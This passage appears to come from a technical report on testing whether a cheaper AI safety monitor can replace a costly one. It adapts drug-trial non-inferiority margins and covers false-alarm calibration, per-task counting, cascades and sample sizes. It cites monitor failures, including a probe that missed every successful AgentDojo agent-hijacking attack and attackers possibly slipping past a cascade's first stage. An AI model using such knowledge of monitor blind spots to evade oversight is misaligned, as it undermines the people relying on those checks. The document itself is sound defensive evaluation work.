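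| Cost | Delay, memory, human review and lost work | Alarms on safe attempts against detected unsafe ones |

The results can then support one of three claims. The weakest, "representation accessibility", is that the activations contain enough information about the target for a probe to rank new cases. The second, "restricted predictive value", is that the probe improves the predictions of a capable text-based monitor with access to the same information. The strongest, "alarm-policy validity", is that a threshold fixed on separate data also keeps false alarms within a set limit and catches enough harmful cases. Gao required it to catch at least 80% of them at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. A developer who wants to replace a monitor needs evidence for this last claim, and none of the four experiments provided it.

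| Data set | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection rate, 5% budget | Detection rate, 10% budget | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A high-stakes request | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | Restricted predictive value |
| LASR | A refusal by the model | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | Restricted predictive value |
| AgentDojo | An attack that succeeds | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | Representation accessibility |
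| ST-WebAgentBench | A browser task that fails | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

The first two rows show monitors that combine a probe with text features, and the other two show probes alone. Adding a probe to the text features raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 points on the first data set and 11 points on the second.

The AgentDojo probe in the table, which averages activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. Its AUROC of 0.922 comes from comparing single attempts, whereas the threshold was applied to cases. Gao scored each case by the highest-scoring safe attempt out of as many as ten. To limit false alarms, the threshold had to be higher than nearly all of those maximum scores, and no successful attack scored that high. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases with a successful attack and therefore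 labels the evidence insufficient, but with 0 of 38 caught, the upper limit of a 95% interval for the true detection rate is about 9%.

Other monitors in the same experiment had the opposite problem. Their thresholds were set to allow at most 10% false alarms, but a probe on the request's last token raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-based monitor in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had been alike, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many, so the two sets probably differed.

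On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Being 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5% requires at least 59, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor raised no false alarms. Gao does not count this as a success.

AUROC and alarm performance can even move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A non-inferiority test on AUROC with a margin of 0.01 would have rejected the better alarm. (The same approach failed at the 5% budget, where detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%.)

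### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Any monitor can raise its detection rate by flagging more, so that rate means little without the false-alarm rate. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested it on recorded AgentDojo sessions with two models in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*.

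| Model running the prompt | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On AUROC or detection rate alone, Llama looks as good as Claude. It also raises more than four times as many false alarms. To compare them fairly, a developer would raise Llama's threshold until its false-alarm rate was also 3.8% and then compare detection rates. (Kramár and colleagues instead combine the two kinds of error into one weighted figure for Gemini's probes.)

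Giving both monitors the same numerical threshold does not solve this, because models use the scale differently. In one session that Apollo Research describes, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. Sonnet 4.6 rated the severity 2 out of 10, and GPT-5.4 Nano rated it 8. With a threshold of 7 for both, only GPT-5.4 Nano would have raised an alarm. Each monitor needs its own threshold, which the developer sets using harmless conversations that are not in the test.

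Both monitors also have to be tested on the same harmless conversations. A simple classifier trained by Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. So a cheap monitor that wrongly flags 10% of easy conversations may be much worse than a costly one that wrongly flags 10% of hard ones.

Even then, the false-alarm rates in the test can differ from the intended ones. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, one monitor ranked failures well but had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% when the target was 5%. A developer should therefore report each monitor's actual false-alarm rate in the test. A stricter approach is to set one margin for lost detections and another for extra false alarms, and to require the cheaper monitor to pass both tests.

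The detection rate measured at a single false-alarm rate can change a lot from one test set to the next. With 10,000 harmless test conversations, for example, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore chose their log-scaled AUROC, which averages detection rates over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On a linear axis, the lower range would get only an eleventh of the weight. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the same measure for very strong classifiers.

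Log-scaled AUROC is useful for choosing among designs, but it averages performance across false-alarm rates. A monitor that catches 40% of harmful conversations at false-alarm rates below 1% and 80% at higher rates gets the same score as one that catches 60% throughout. A service that can tolerate only 0.05% false alarms would operate outside the measured range. Before replacing a monitor, the developer still has to test the replacement at the threshold it will use.

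### What counts as one false alarm

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and some monitors check every step. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% rate per step, this comes to 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives the same formula and points out that checking more steps in this way catches more harm mainly by allowing more false alarms.

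Errors within a task are often not independent, so developers have to measure the false-alarm rate per task rather than calculate it from the rate per step. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of steps in ten-step tasks, the rate per task is 5% when it flags either every step of a task or none, and 50% when no two false alarms fall in the same task.

Small differences between monitors grow in the same way. Suppose the costly monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of steps and the cheap one 1%. A developer who allows a margin of one percentage point per step might call the cheap monitor non-inferior. Over 20 independent steps, however, the chance of at least one false flag is 9.5% with the costly monitor and 18.2% with the cheap one, so users would have nearly twice as many tasks interrupted.

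*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had language models check written reasoning for errors one step at a time, and counted a text as flagged if the monitor flagged any step. The strongest monitor, Claude Fable 5, wrongly flagged about 3% of sound texts, while DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly flagged about 82%. The weaker monitors produced most of the extra false alarms, which is a warning for anyone replacing a strong monitor with a cheaper one.

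The remedy is to count alarms per conversation or task from the start. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. To control this risk, *E-valuator* (2025) records the highest score the monitor gives during each harmless task and sets the threshold from those maximums, so a task with many steps still counts once. Counting per conversation or task also makes it possible to compare a probe that scores every token with a language model that gives one verdict per message.

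Counting by task also creates a problem if harmful tasks are longer than harmless ones, since a longer task gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. In the *RESCUE* study, every failed robot episode ran until the time limit. A monitor that only counted the steps since the robot last made progress had an AUROC of 0.979, which fell to 0.637 after the researchers corrected for episode length.

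The choice of unit also affects detection rates. When Gao counted one attempt per AgentDojo case, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 successful attacks at the 5% budget. With ten attempts per case, it caught 2 of 38. These numbers are small, but they show why a developer whose agent runs each task once should not rely on a test that allowed ten attempts.

### The monitor or the whole system

Suppose a developer can afford to run the costly monitor on only a random tenth of traffic. If that monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations it reads, it catches 9% of all harmful conversations. A cheap monitor that reads all traffic and catches 80% of harmful conversations would score 10 points lower on the same test set, but it would catch almost nine times as many harmful conversations in deployment.

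This is a good argument if cost is what limits the costly monitor's coverage and the cheap one will read everything. The cheap monitor's advantage shrinks if the developer already directs the costly one at suspicious traffic, and becomes a disadvantage if the costly one already reads everything.

| What the costly monitor reads | Harm it catches | Harm the cheap monitor catches | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
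| A random tenth of traffic | 9% | 80% | +71 points |
| A suspicious tenth containing 70% of the harm | 63% | 80% | +17 points |
| Everything | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

In the last row, the share of harmful conversations that get through doubles from 10% to 20%. A developer in that position may argue that cheap monitors allow wider coverage, but its own users won't get that benefit. With these detection rates, the cheap monitor catches more harm only if the costly one would cover less than 89% of it (80 / 90).

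Wider coverage also brings more false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a costly monitor that reads a random tenth of a million harmless conversations raises 1,000 false alarms, and a cheap one that reads them all raises 10,000. If reviewers can handle only 1,000, the cheap monitor has to run at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and its detection rate will be lower than 80%. A fair comparison therefore sets both monitors to create the same amount of work for reviewers.

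The developer should also compare the replacement with other ways of spending the same money, such as a cascade, which might do better than either monitor alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their two-stage systems sometimes slightly outperformed the costly classifier on its own. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removes many false alarms and few true detections. They caution that the gain might disappear if attackers look for ways past the first stage.

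Screening for bowel cancer is a close parallel from medicine. Colonoscopy, a camera examination, is thorough but unpleasant, while the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects traces of blood in a stool sample, is cheaper. Castells Garangou, Quintero and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of invitation to colonoscopy versus faecal immunochemical test screening*, randomly assigned 57,404 people in Spain to an invitation for one colonoscopy or for a FIT every two years. After ten years, 0.22% of the colonoscopy group and 0.24% of the FIT group had died of bowel cancer. At the upper end of the 95% interval, deaths were 0.10 percentage points higher with FIT, within the trial's margin of 0.16 points. That margin was generous, since it would have allowed a death rate of almost 0.38% with FIT.

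The trial compared people invited for a colonoscopy with people invited for FIT, whether or not they accepted. According to NEJM Clinician, only 20% of those invited for a colonoscopy had one, while about 40% of those invited for FIT did at least one test. MDedge's *Fecal Immunochemical Test Found Cancers, Missed Precancerous Adenomas* reports that in the first round of screening, doctors found cancer in 30 people in the colonoscopy group and 33 in the FIT group. Among people who were screened, colonoscopy found cancer in 0.5% and FIT in 0.3%. Colonoscopy was also far better at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. FIT was as good as colonoscopy for cancers found per person invited, but not for cancers found per person screened or for adenomas.

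Castells Garangou and colleagues limit their conclusion to the participation they observed. A commentary in ACP's *In adults aged 50 to 69 y, invitation to screening with FIT* (2025) notes that the result may not apply in North America, where more people might accept a colonoscopy. Similarly, a claim that depends on the costly monitor reading a tenth of traffic needs a new test if falling prices would let it read half.

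The margin has to refer to the same quantity as the test. If a monitor's detection rate falls by 5 points, the system misses an extra 5% of all harm when the monitor reads all traffic, but an extra half a percent when it reads a random tenth. Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)*, found a similar dependence in simulated trials of weight-management drugs. Researchers derive the margin from the standard drug's advantage over a placebo, and that advantage varied with how the analysis handled events such as patients stopping treatment. A margin taken from earlier trials can therefore be wrong for a new one, even if the trials appear to address the same question.

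## Choosing the margin

Any cheap monitor is non-inferior if the margin is wide enough, so the strength of the claim depends on how well the developer can justify the margin. Drug regulators derive margins from earlier trials of the standard treatment. This method gives margins that are far too wide for monitors, so developers need to base the margin on the harm that can result from conversations the monitor misses.

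### M1 and M2 in drug trials

When an effective treatment for a dangerous illness already exists, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with the existing one, but regulators also want to know whether the new drug works at all. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) therefore uses two margins.

M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. A new drug that loses less than M1 is still better than a placebo. Earlier trials only estimate this effect, so researchers usually set M1 cautiously, at the smallest effect in the 95% confidence interval. M2 is the largest loss that is medically acceptable. Choosing it takes judgment, but it can never be larger than M1.

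The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the existing drug, streptokinase, had reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the interval, 2.1 points, was M1. The agency decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

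The FDA is stricter about M1 than M2 when a trial narrowly misses the margin. A drug that fails on M1 may have no effect at all, so the FDA would rarely approve it. With M2, it may accept a trial that rules out a loss of 52% of the effect when the plan was to rule out 50%.

The European Medicines Agency works through a similar calculation in its draft guideline (consultation closed May 2026). An existing treatment improves patients' scores by 13 points more than a placebo, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. With a margin of 4, a new treatment that passes keeps at least (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%, of the effect. Requiring well over 0% gives some protection in case the existing treatment works less well now than in the old trials. In the new trial, the new treatment scores 5 points higher than the existing one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The whole interval is above −4, so the new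 treatment passes.

### Fixed margins and the synthesis approach

Setting a margin first and then testing against it is called the fixed-margin approach. The synthesis approach instead combines the old and new trials in one calculation. The new treatment keeps at least 60% of the existing one's effect if its difference from the existing treatment, plus 40% of that treatment's effect, is at least zero. In the European example, the estimate of this sum is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2. The standard errors are 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones, which combine to

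√(3.06² + (0.4 × 1.53)²) ≈ 3.12

The 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 16.3. It lies above zero, so the new treatment passes this test too.

The synthesis approach is easier to pass. If the new treatment had scored only 1.5 points higher than the existing one, its interval would have started at −4.5, so it would have failed with the fixed margin of 4. The synthesis interval would have started at about 0.6, so the treatment would have passed. The fixed-margin approach is stricter because it uses the cautious end of both intervals, which has the same effect as adding the two standard errors together. The synthesis approach squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root, which always gives a smaller number.

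The European Medicines Agency may accept the synthesis approach as evidence that a drug is better than a placebo. The agency does not accept it as evidence that a drug is close enough to the existing one, because researchers specify only what fraction of the existing drug's effect to preserve, so nobody can judge beforehand what the actual loss would mean for patients. A developer replacing a monitor needs to judge beforehand what a loss would mean, so the fixed-margin approach is the better model.

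### Why half the effect is too much for a monitor to lose

Suppose that tests put the costly monitor's detection rate at 90%, with an interval from 88% to 92%. Without a monitor the rate is zero, so M1 is 88 points, using the lower end of the interval. If the cheap monitor had to preserve half of this effect, the margin would be 44 points. It could then catch as few as 46% of harmful conversations and still count as "as good" as the costly monitor, although it would miss 540 in every 1,000 instead of 100.

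Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a reduction of 81.6 percentage points. A replacement that preserved half of that reduction would let about 45% of jailbreaks succeed, about ten times as many as with the original classifiers.

Preserving half of the effect made sense for streptokinase because the whole effect was small, and half of it was about one death per 100 patients. The European Medicines Agency warns that a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable, and that researchers who choose a fraction to preserve must still explain what losing the rest would mean for patients. The FDA notes that a large effect may call for a stricter M2, because a trial of practical size can then show that the drug keeps more of the effect. The FDA commonly uses margins of 10 to 15 percentage points for antibiotics, which have very large effects.

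M1 also depends on which effect the developer measures, as in the drug trials that Mütze and colleagues simulated. If the AI model itself refuses 80% of harmful requests, a monitor can prevent at most 20 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. If the monitor detects at least 88% of those, M1 is about 18 percentage points when the developer measures harmful answers and 88 points when the developer measures detection.

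### A margin based on harm

To justify a margin medically, the European Medicines Agency suggests relating it to outcomes that matter to patients. The corresponding outcome for a monitor is the harm that follows when it misses something. A developer can calculate the margin from three numbers:

margin = tolerated extra harms per year / (harmful attempts per year × chance that a missed attempt causes serious harm)

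Suppose that users make 2,000 harmful attempts a year, that one missed attempt in 1,000 leads to serious harm, and that the developer will tolerate 0.02 additional serious harms a year, or one every 50 years. The margin is 0.02 / (2,000 × 0.001) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. A cheap monitor at this limit would miss 20 more attempts a year than the costly one.

The numbers are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them.

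| Harmful attempts per year | Serious harms per 1,000 misses | Tolerated extra harms per year | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 |

In the last row, the margin exceeds M1, so with those inputs the developer could switch off monitoring and stay within its tolerance. Either the service does not need a monitor or one of the inputs is wrong.

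Two of the inputs are hard to estimate. A developer cannot count all harmful attempts, because it does not see the ones its monitor misses. If reviewers confirm 1,800 attempts a year and the monitor detects 90%, the total is 2,000. If the monitor detects only 60% of real attacks, the total is 3,000, and the margin shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.67. The chance that a miss leads to serious harm is even less certain, because such harms are so rare that experts have no useful record of past cases to base an estimate on.

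If the number of attempts could range from 1,000 to 4,000 and the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the margin could range from 0.05 to 20 points. A developer following the practice for M1 would use the cautious end, but a margin of 0.05 points would require an enormous test. The calculation is still useful because critics can dispute each input separately, and because it shows when a margin is plainly too wide. Even the most favourable inputs here do not justify the 44-point margin that comes from preserving half the effect.

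The third input, the tolerated increase, is a decision about acceptable risk. Some other industries have numerical risk limits, but AI developers would have to choose or adopt one.

The formula also gives every harmful attempt the same weight. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 attempts carry most of the risk, for example because they come from people with the skills to build a weapon. A loss of 1 percentage point means 20 more misses, and if all 20 came from this group, the cheap monitor would miss an additional 40% of the 50 most dangerous attempts. The developer should therefore set separate margins for categories of harm that differ greatly in severity.

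A round number may be good enough when little is at stake. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) uses a margin of 2 points of accuracy to test how typing errors affect models that make routine software decisions, such as which department should handle a customer's message. For the monitor in the example, 2 points would mean 40 more missed attacks a year.

### Differences and ratios

If the costly monitor misses 1% of harmful conversations and the cheap one misses 2%, the cheap one is worse by 1 percentage point but misses twice as many. A developer may accept this result if they set the margin as a difference, but probably would not if they set it as a ratio.

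The table compares a margin of 1 point with a margin of 25% more misses. Each entry is the highest miss rate at which the cheap monitor is still within the margin.

| Costly monitor's miss rate | Limit with a margin of 1 point | Limit with a margin of 25% more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 11% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 41% | 50% |

The ratio is stricter when the costly monitor is very good and more lenient when it is poor.

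Drug regulators express the margin as either a difference or a ratio, depending on which is more stable from one trial to the next. In an example from the FDA, a drug always reduces treatment failures by a quarter compared with a placebo. In a severely ill population, failures fall from 80% to 60%, a difference of 20 points. In a healthier population, they fall from 20% to 15%, a difference of only 5 points. Researchers who applied a 20-point margin from the first population to the second could approve a new drug with a failure rate of nearly 35%, far worse than the placebo's 20%.

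This problem arose with clot-dissolving drugs. Deaths after heart attacks were declining, so a margin fixed in percentage points became too generous, and the FDA switched to ratios. A later drug, tenecteplase, was compared with alteplase, which had cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk with a placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 times the placebo risk. The margin for the ratio between the two drugs was therefore 0.89 / 0.78, or 1.14. The upper confidence limit for that ratio in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

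For monitors, a ratio of miss rates shows the relative increase in harm without estimates of how many attempts there are or how often they succeed. If the cheap monitor misses 25% more attempts, and its misses are no more dangerous on average, it lets through 25% more harm. But the ratio is relative to the present amount of harm, so a 25% increase may be negligible on one service and intolerable on another. The worse the costly monitor is, the easier the test is to pass.

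The developer must also specify whether the ratio compares misses or detections. When misses double from 1% to 2%, detections fall from 99% to 98%, a relative decline of only about 1%. The ScreenTrustCAD mammography study allowed a 15% relative reduction in detected cancers. If a costly monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations, the same margin would allow a cheaper monitor to detect 76.5%, raising misses from 10% to 23.5%.

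Ratios are also unstable when there are few misses. If two monitors miss 10 and 15 conversations in separate sets of 1,000, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 3.3. The interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +1.5 percentage points, which is narrow enough to test against a margin of 2 points.

A difference in miss rates is the better main margin if the developer has a reasonable estimate of the number of attempts, because it can be used directly in the harm calculation. A limit on the ratio is also useful when the costly monitor misses very little, because a margin of 1 percentage point could then allow harm to double.

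### Separate margins for misses and false alarms

A developer needs to justify the margins for misses and false alarms separately, because extra misses harm the victims of misuse, while extra false alarms affect ordinary users and the staff who review flags. Suppose a service has a million harmless conversations a day and its reviewers could handle 500 more flags. The margin for false alarms is then 0.05 percentage points. If the costly monitor already flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, those 500 flags would double the false alarms, so the developer should also ask whether users would accept that.

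The margin can be much wider for the first stage of a cascade, where the limit depends on how much extra computing the developer will pay for.

The cheap monitor should have to pass both tests. As with TOST, this requires no statistical correction, but a good monitor is more likely to fail than if it had to pass only one. If a monitor has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, its chance of passing both is 81%.

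A developer could instead combine misses and false alarms into one weighted score with a single margin. A cheaper monitor that interrupts users with fewer false alarms could then pass despite missing more attacks. That may be a reasonable trade, but the developer has to choose the weights before seeing the results, and the weights are as hard to justify as two separate margins.

### Whether savings justify a wider margin

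Some loss is acceptable because the replacement has another advantage. This raises the question of whether a larger advantage should allow a larger loss.

The European Medicines Agency says that researchers planning a trial may not widen the margin because they expect the new drug to be safer or more convenient. If the trial then demonstrates such an advantage, the agency can weigh it against a modest loss of effect when deciding on approval. It recommends testing the advantage as a separate outcome. Researchers also may not choose a margin because a trial of affordable size could meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out an important loss, they should admit that they cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

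The FDA is more flexible and allows a wider M2 if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage, or if treatment failure would not cause death or other irreversible harm. It also considers practicality. In large heart-disease trials, M2 is rarely less than half of the existing drug's effect, even where a smaller loss might be the reasonable limit, because a trial with a smaller M2 would need too many patients. The MASAI researchers likewise considered the work saved for radiologists when they allowed up to 20% more interval cancers.

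*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) includes savings in its test of whether a language model can replace people who label data. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. It then subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's score because human labels cost more. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70%. With an allowance of 20 points, the expert's score drops to 65% and the model wins, if there are enough items to rule out chance. A model that wins against at least half the annotators can replace them.

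Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. Experts get the largest allowance partly because replacing them saves the most money. For monitors, the same reasoning would allow the largest drop in performance where the existing monitor is most expensive, and developers may well be using their most expensive monitors against the most dangerous misuse.

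The researchers also chose their recommended values partly by seeing which ones separated good models from bad. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every data set, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. These results show which values make the test informative, but not how much loss is harmless. The researchers accept any value that users can justify, and list the consequences of labelling mistakes as one possible reason.

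Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) set the margin more carefully in a successor, *AltRA-Test*. They also cite lower costs as the reason for having a margin, but make it 10% of the disagreement among the human annotators. If agreement is 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the margin is 0.01, and if agreement is 0.2, the margin is 0.08. They chose the 10% using simulated data with known correct answers. In that data, models less accurate than the humans passed less than 5% of the time, while more accurate ones passed 98% of the time with 200 items. On real images with known labels, 8 of the 9 model set-ups at least as accurate as the humans passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

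This margin has the same weakness as a ratio of miss rates, since it widens as the reference gets worse. Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random could pass the test when human agreement was below 0.1, so they advise against using it when agreement is below 0.2.

A replacement's expected advantages may not materialise, which is one objection to counting them when choosing the margin. This objection is weaker for monitors than for drugs, because a developer can measure the savings accurately before the test. A more serious difference is who benefits. A patient who takes a slightly less effective drug may have fewer side effects, but when a developer installs a cheaper monitor, the developer saves money and other people suffer the additional harm.

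A developer who still wants to count savings can at least state how much it saves per additional serious harm. Suppose the cheap monitor saves $10 million a year and its detection rate is 3 percentage points lower. With the inputs used earlier, it would miss 60 more cases and allow 0.06 more serious harms a year, so the developer would save about $167 million per additional harm. If a miss is ten times as likely to cause harm, the figure falls to about $17 million. Whether either amount is acceptable depends on how severe a "serious harm" is, which could range from one injury to an epidemic.

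The argument is stronger if the developer spends the savings on monitoring more traffic. The additional detections should then count toward the outcome being compared, and the margin can stay the same.

### The criticism that margins are arbitrary

Patrick Phillips, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the margin "essentially arbitrary". In practice, it is the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept, according to *Limitations of Non-Inferiority Designs and Pragmatic Trials as Alternatives* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips also cites a 2007 article by Garattini and Bertele, who wanted to ban non-inferiority trials. They considered the trials unethical because, in their view, patients have no interest in treatments that may be slightly worse.

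Published margins give this criticism some support. Althunian, de Boer and colleagues (2017) reviewed margins in double-blind trials and found that, of 68 that were not based on earlier trials of the standard treatment, 42 relied on expert opinion. *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* covers 285 cancer trials. Among those that measured the time until an event such as death, the median margin was a hazard ratio of 1.29, which allows the event rate to be 29% higher with the new treatment. These margins ranged from 1.05 to 2.05, so the most lenient allowed more than double the rate. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, calculated how likely a loss of effect was in each trial and concluded that current margins give too little protection on average.

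Drug companies have also complained about M2. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that they found it "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the FDA's 2010 draft, and that the final version did not redefine it. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, proposed dropping M2 and requiring only M1. This would remove the subjective step, and it is defensible if the only question is whether a drug works. But for the monitor with an M1 of 88 points, a replacement that caught 5% of harmful conversations could pass, because its catch rate would be only 85 points lower.

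Phillips would rather have trials that show an overall benefit. One example is bullous pemphigoid, a blistering skin disease. The standard steroid works well but has serious side effects, while the antibiotic doxycycline is safer but probably less effective. Researchers tested whether doxycycline was non-inferior at controlling blisters after six weeks. They could instead have compared starting with steroids against starting with doxycycline and adding steroids only if needed, and measured which patients were better off after a year. Starting with doxycycline in this way resembles a cascade. A developer who compares whole monitoring systems like this needs no margin if the system with the cheap monitor prevents more harm. This does not help a developer who only wants to spend less.

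In the same session, Johan Verbeeck of Hasselt University presented a method that counts benefits directly. Researchers compare each patient on the new treatment with each patient on the old one, first on the most important outcome. If the two patients do about equally well, they compare the next most important outcome. In a leukaemia trial of a lower drug dose, they would compare survival without relapse first, then severe side effects. The trial would need about 310 patients, compared with about 750 for a non-inferiority trial.

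This approach would be far too lenient for monitors if cost were the tie-breaker. Suppose the costly monitor catches 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and the cheap one catches 450 of those and no others. The cheap monitor loses on 450 conversations. The two tie on the other 550, where the cheap monitor wins on price, so it comes out ahead overall despite catching half as many. According to the slides collected with Phillips, the ranking of outcomes and the definition of a tie are also debatable judgments.

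Stating the margin at least lets outsiders see how much loss the developer considers acceptable, which they can't learn from a report of "no significant difference". The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives about the margin. For monitors, developers could consult biosecurity specialists and others who do not profit from the savings.

Developers should also publish the whole confidence interval, so that readers who prefer another margin can apply it.

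## How many test cases the claim needs

A developer can use a margin of 1 or 2 percentage points only with enough harmful conversations to test it. The number needed depends on the margin and on how often the two monitors disagree.

### Why both monitors should score the same cases

As the earlier example with 1,000 harmful conversations showed, running both monitors on the same cases gives a narrower interval, and only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* makes the same point about medical tests. If two tests give the same result, they lead to the same treatment, so the patient does equally well with either. The FOAM study, the example in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, relied on this. Infertile women had two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, and the researchers randomly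 assigned only those whose results disagreed to treatment based on one test or the other.

The discordance rate is the share of cases that one monitor gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example with 1,000 conversations, it was 7% (40 + 30 cases).

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) shows how much the discordance rate matters. The study compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees before it answers questions. Two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), and the smallest difference between them that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 8.3 points. Other comparisons had discordance rates of 2.5% to 7.5%. At those rates, by the same formula, 200 questions are enough to detect differences of 3.1 to 5.4 points.

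Developers can work out a plausible range for the discordance rate before testing. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, the rate is at least the difference between the two detection rates and at most what it would be if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. For two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful conversations, the range is 0 to 18%. A probe and a language model that make different mistakes may work well together in a cascade, but the developer needs more cases to show that one can replace the other.

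### The sample-size formula

Each harmful conversation gets a score of +1 if only the cheap monitor catches it, −1 if only the costly one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the cheap monitor's detection rate minus the costly one's. If the monitors are equally good, the variance of a single score is the discordance rate p, because every disagreement contributes (±1)² = 1. The standard error of the average over n conversations is therefore √(p / n).

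With a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the cheap monitor passes if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above −Δ. When the monitors are equally good, the observed difference varies around zero, and 80% of the time it is higher than −0.84 standard errors. The developer therefore has an 80% chance of success if the margin equals 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × √p / Δ)²

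To use a different error rate or chance of success (the test's power), the developer replaces 1.96 or 0.84, respectively, with the matching value. With the original values, 7% discordance and a margin of 2 points, n is about 1,370.

| Discordance rate | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 170 | 390 | 1,570 |
| 7% | 610 | 1,370 | 5,490 |
| 18% | 1,570 | 3,530 | 14,130 |

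Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. The 18% row also shows how many cases each monitor needs without pairing. If each monitor catches 90% of cases and the developer tests them on separate sets of conversations, a 2-point margin requires about 3,530 conversations in each set, or 7,060 in all.

These figures assume that the cheap monitor is exactly as good as the costly one. If it is actually 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, only 1 point of the margin is left, so the developer needs about 5,500 cases, as many as for a 1-point margin with equal monitors. If it is 1 point better, about 610 are enough. A developer who expects a small loss should plan for a larger test, because one with 1,370 cases would probably fail a monitor that is 1 point worse, even though that is within the margin.

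Van den Kroonenberg, Jager and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, planned a paired test of this kind. They wanted to know whether ultrasound read by AI could replace MRI, which is more expensive, in choosing where to take prostate biopsies. Two earlier studies had found discordance rates of 10.1% and 8.9%, so they assumed 10%, with a margin of 5 points. The formula above gives 314 patients, and their more refined method gave 350. They planned to recruit 438 because up to 25% might have unusable images or other problems. (That is slightly too few, since losing a quarter of 438 leaves 329. They would have needed 467.)

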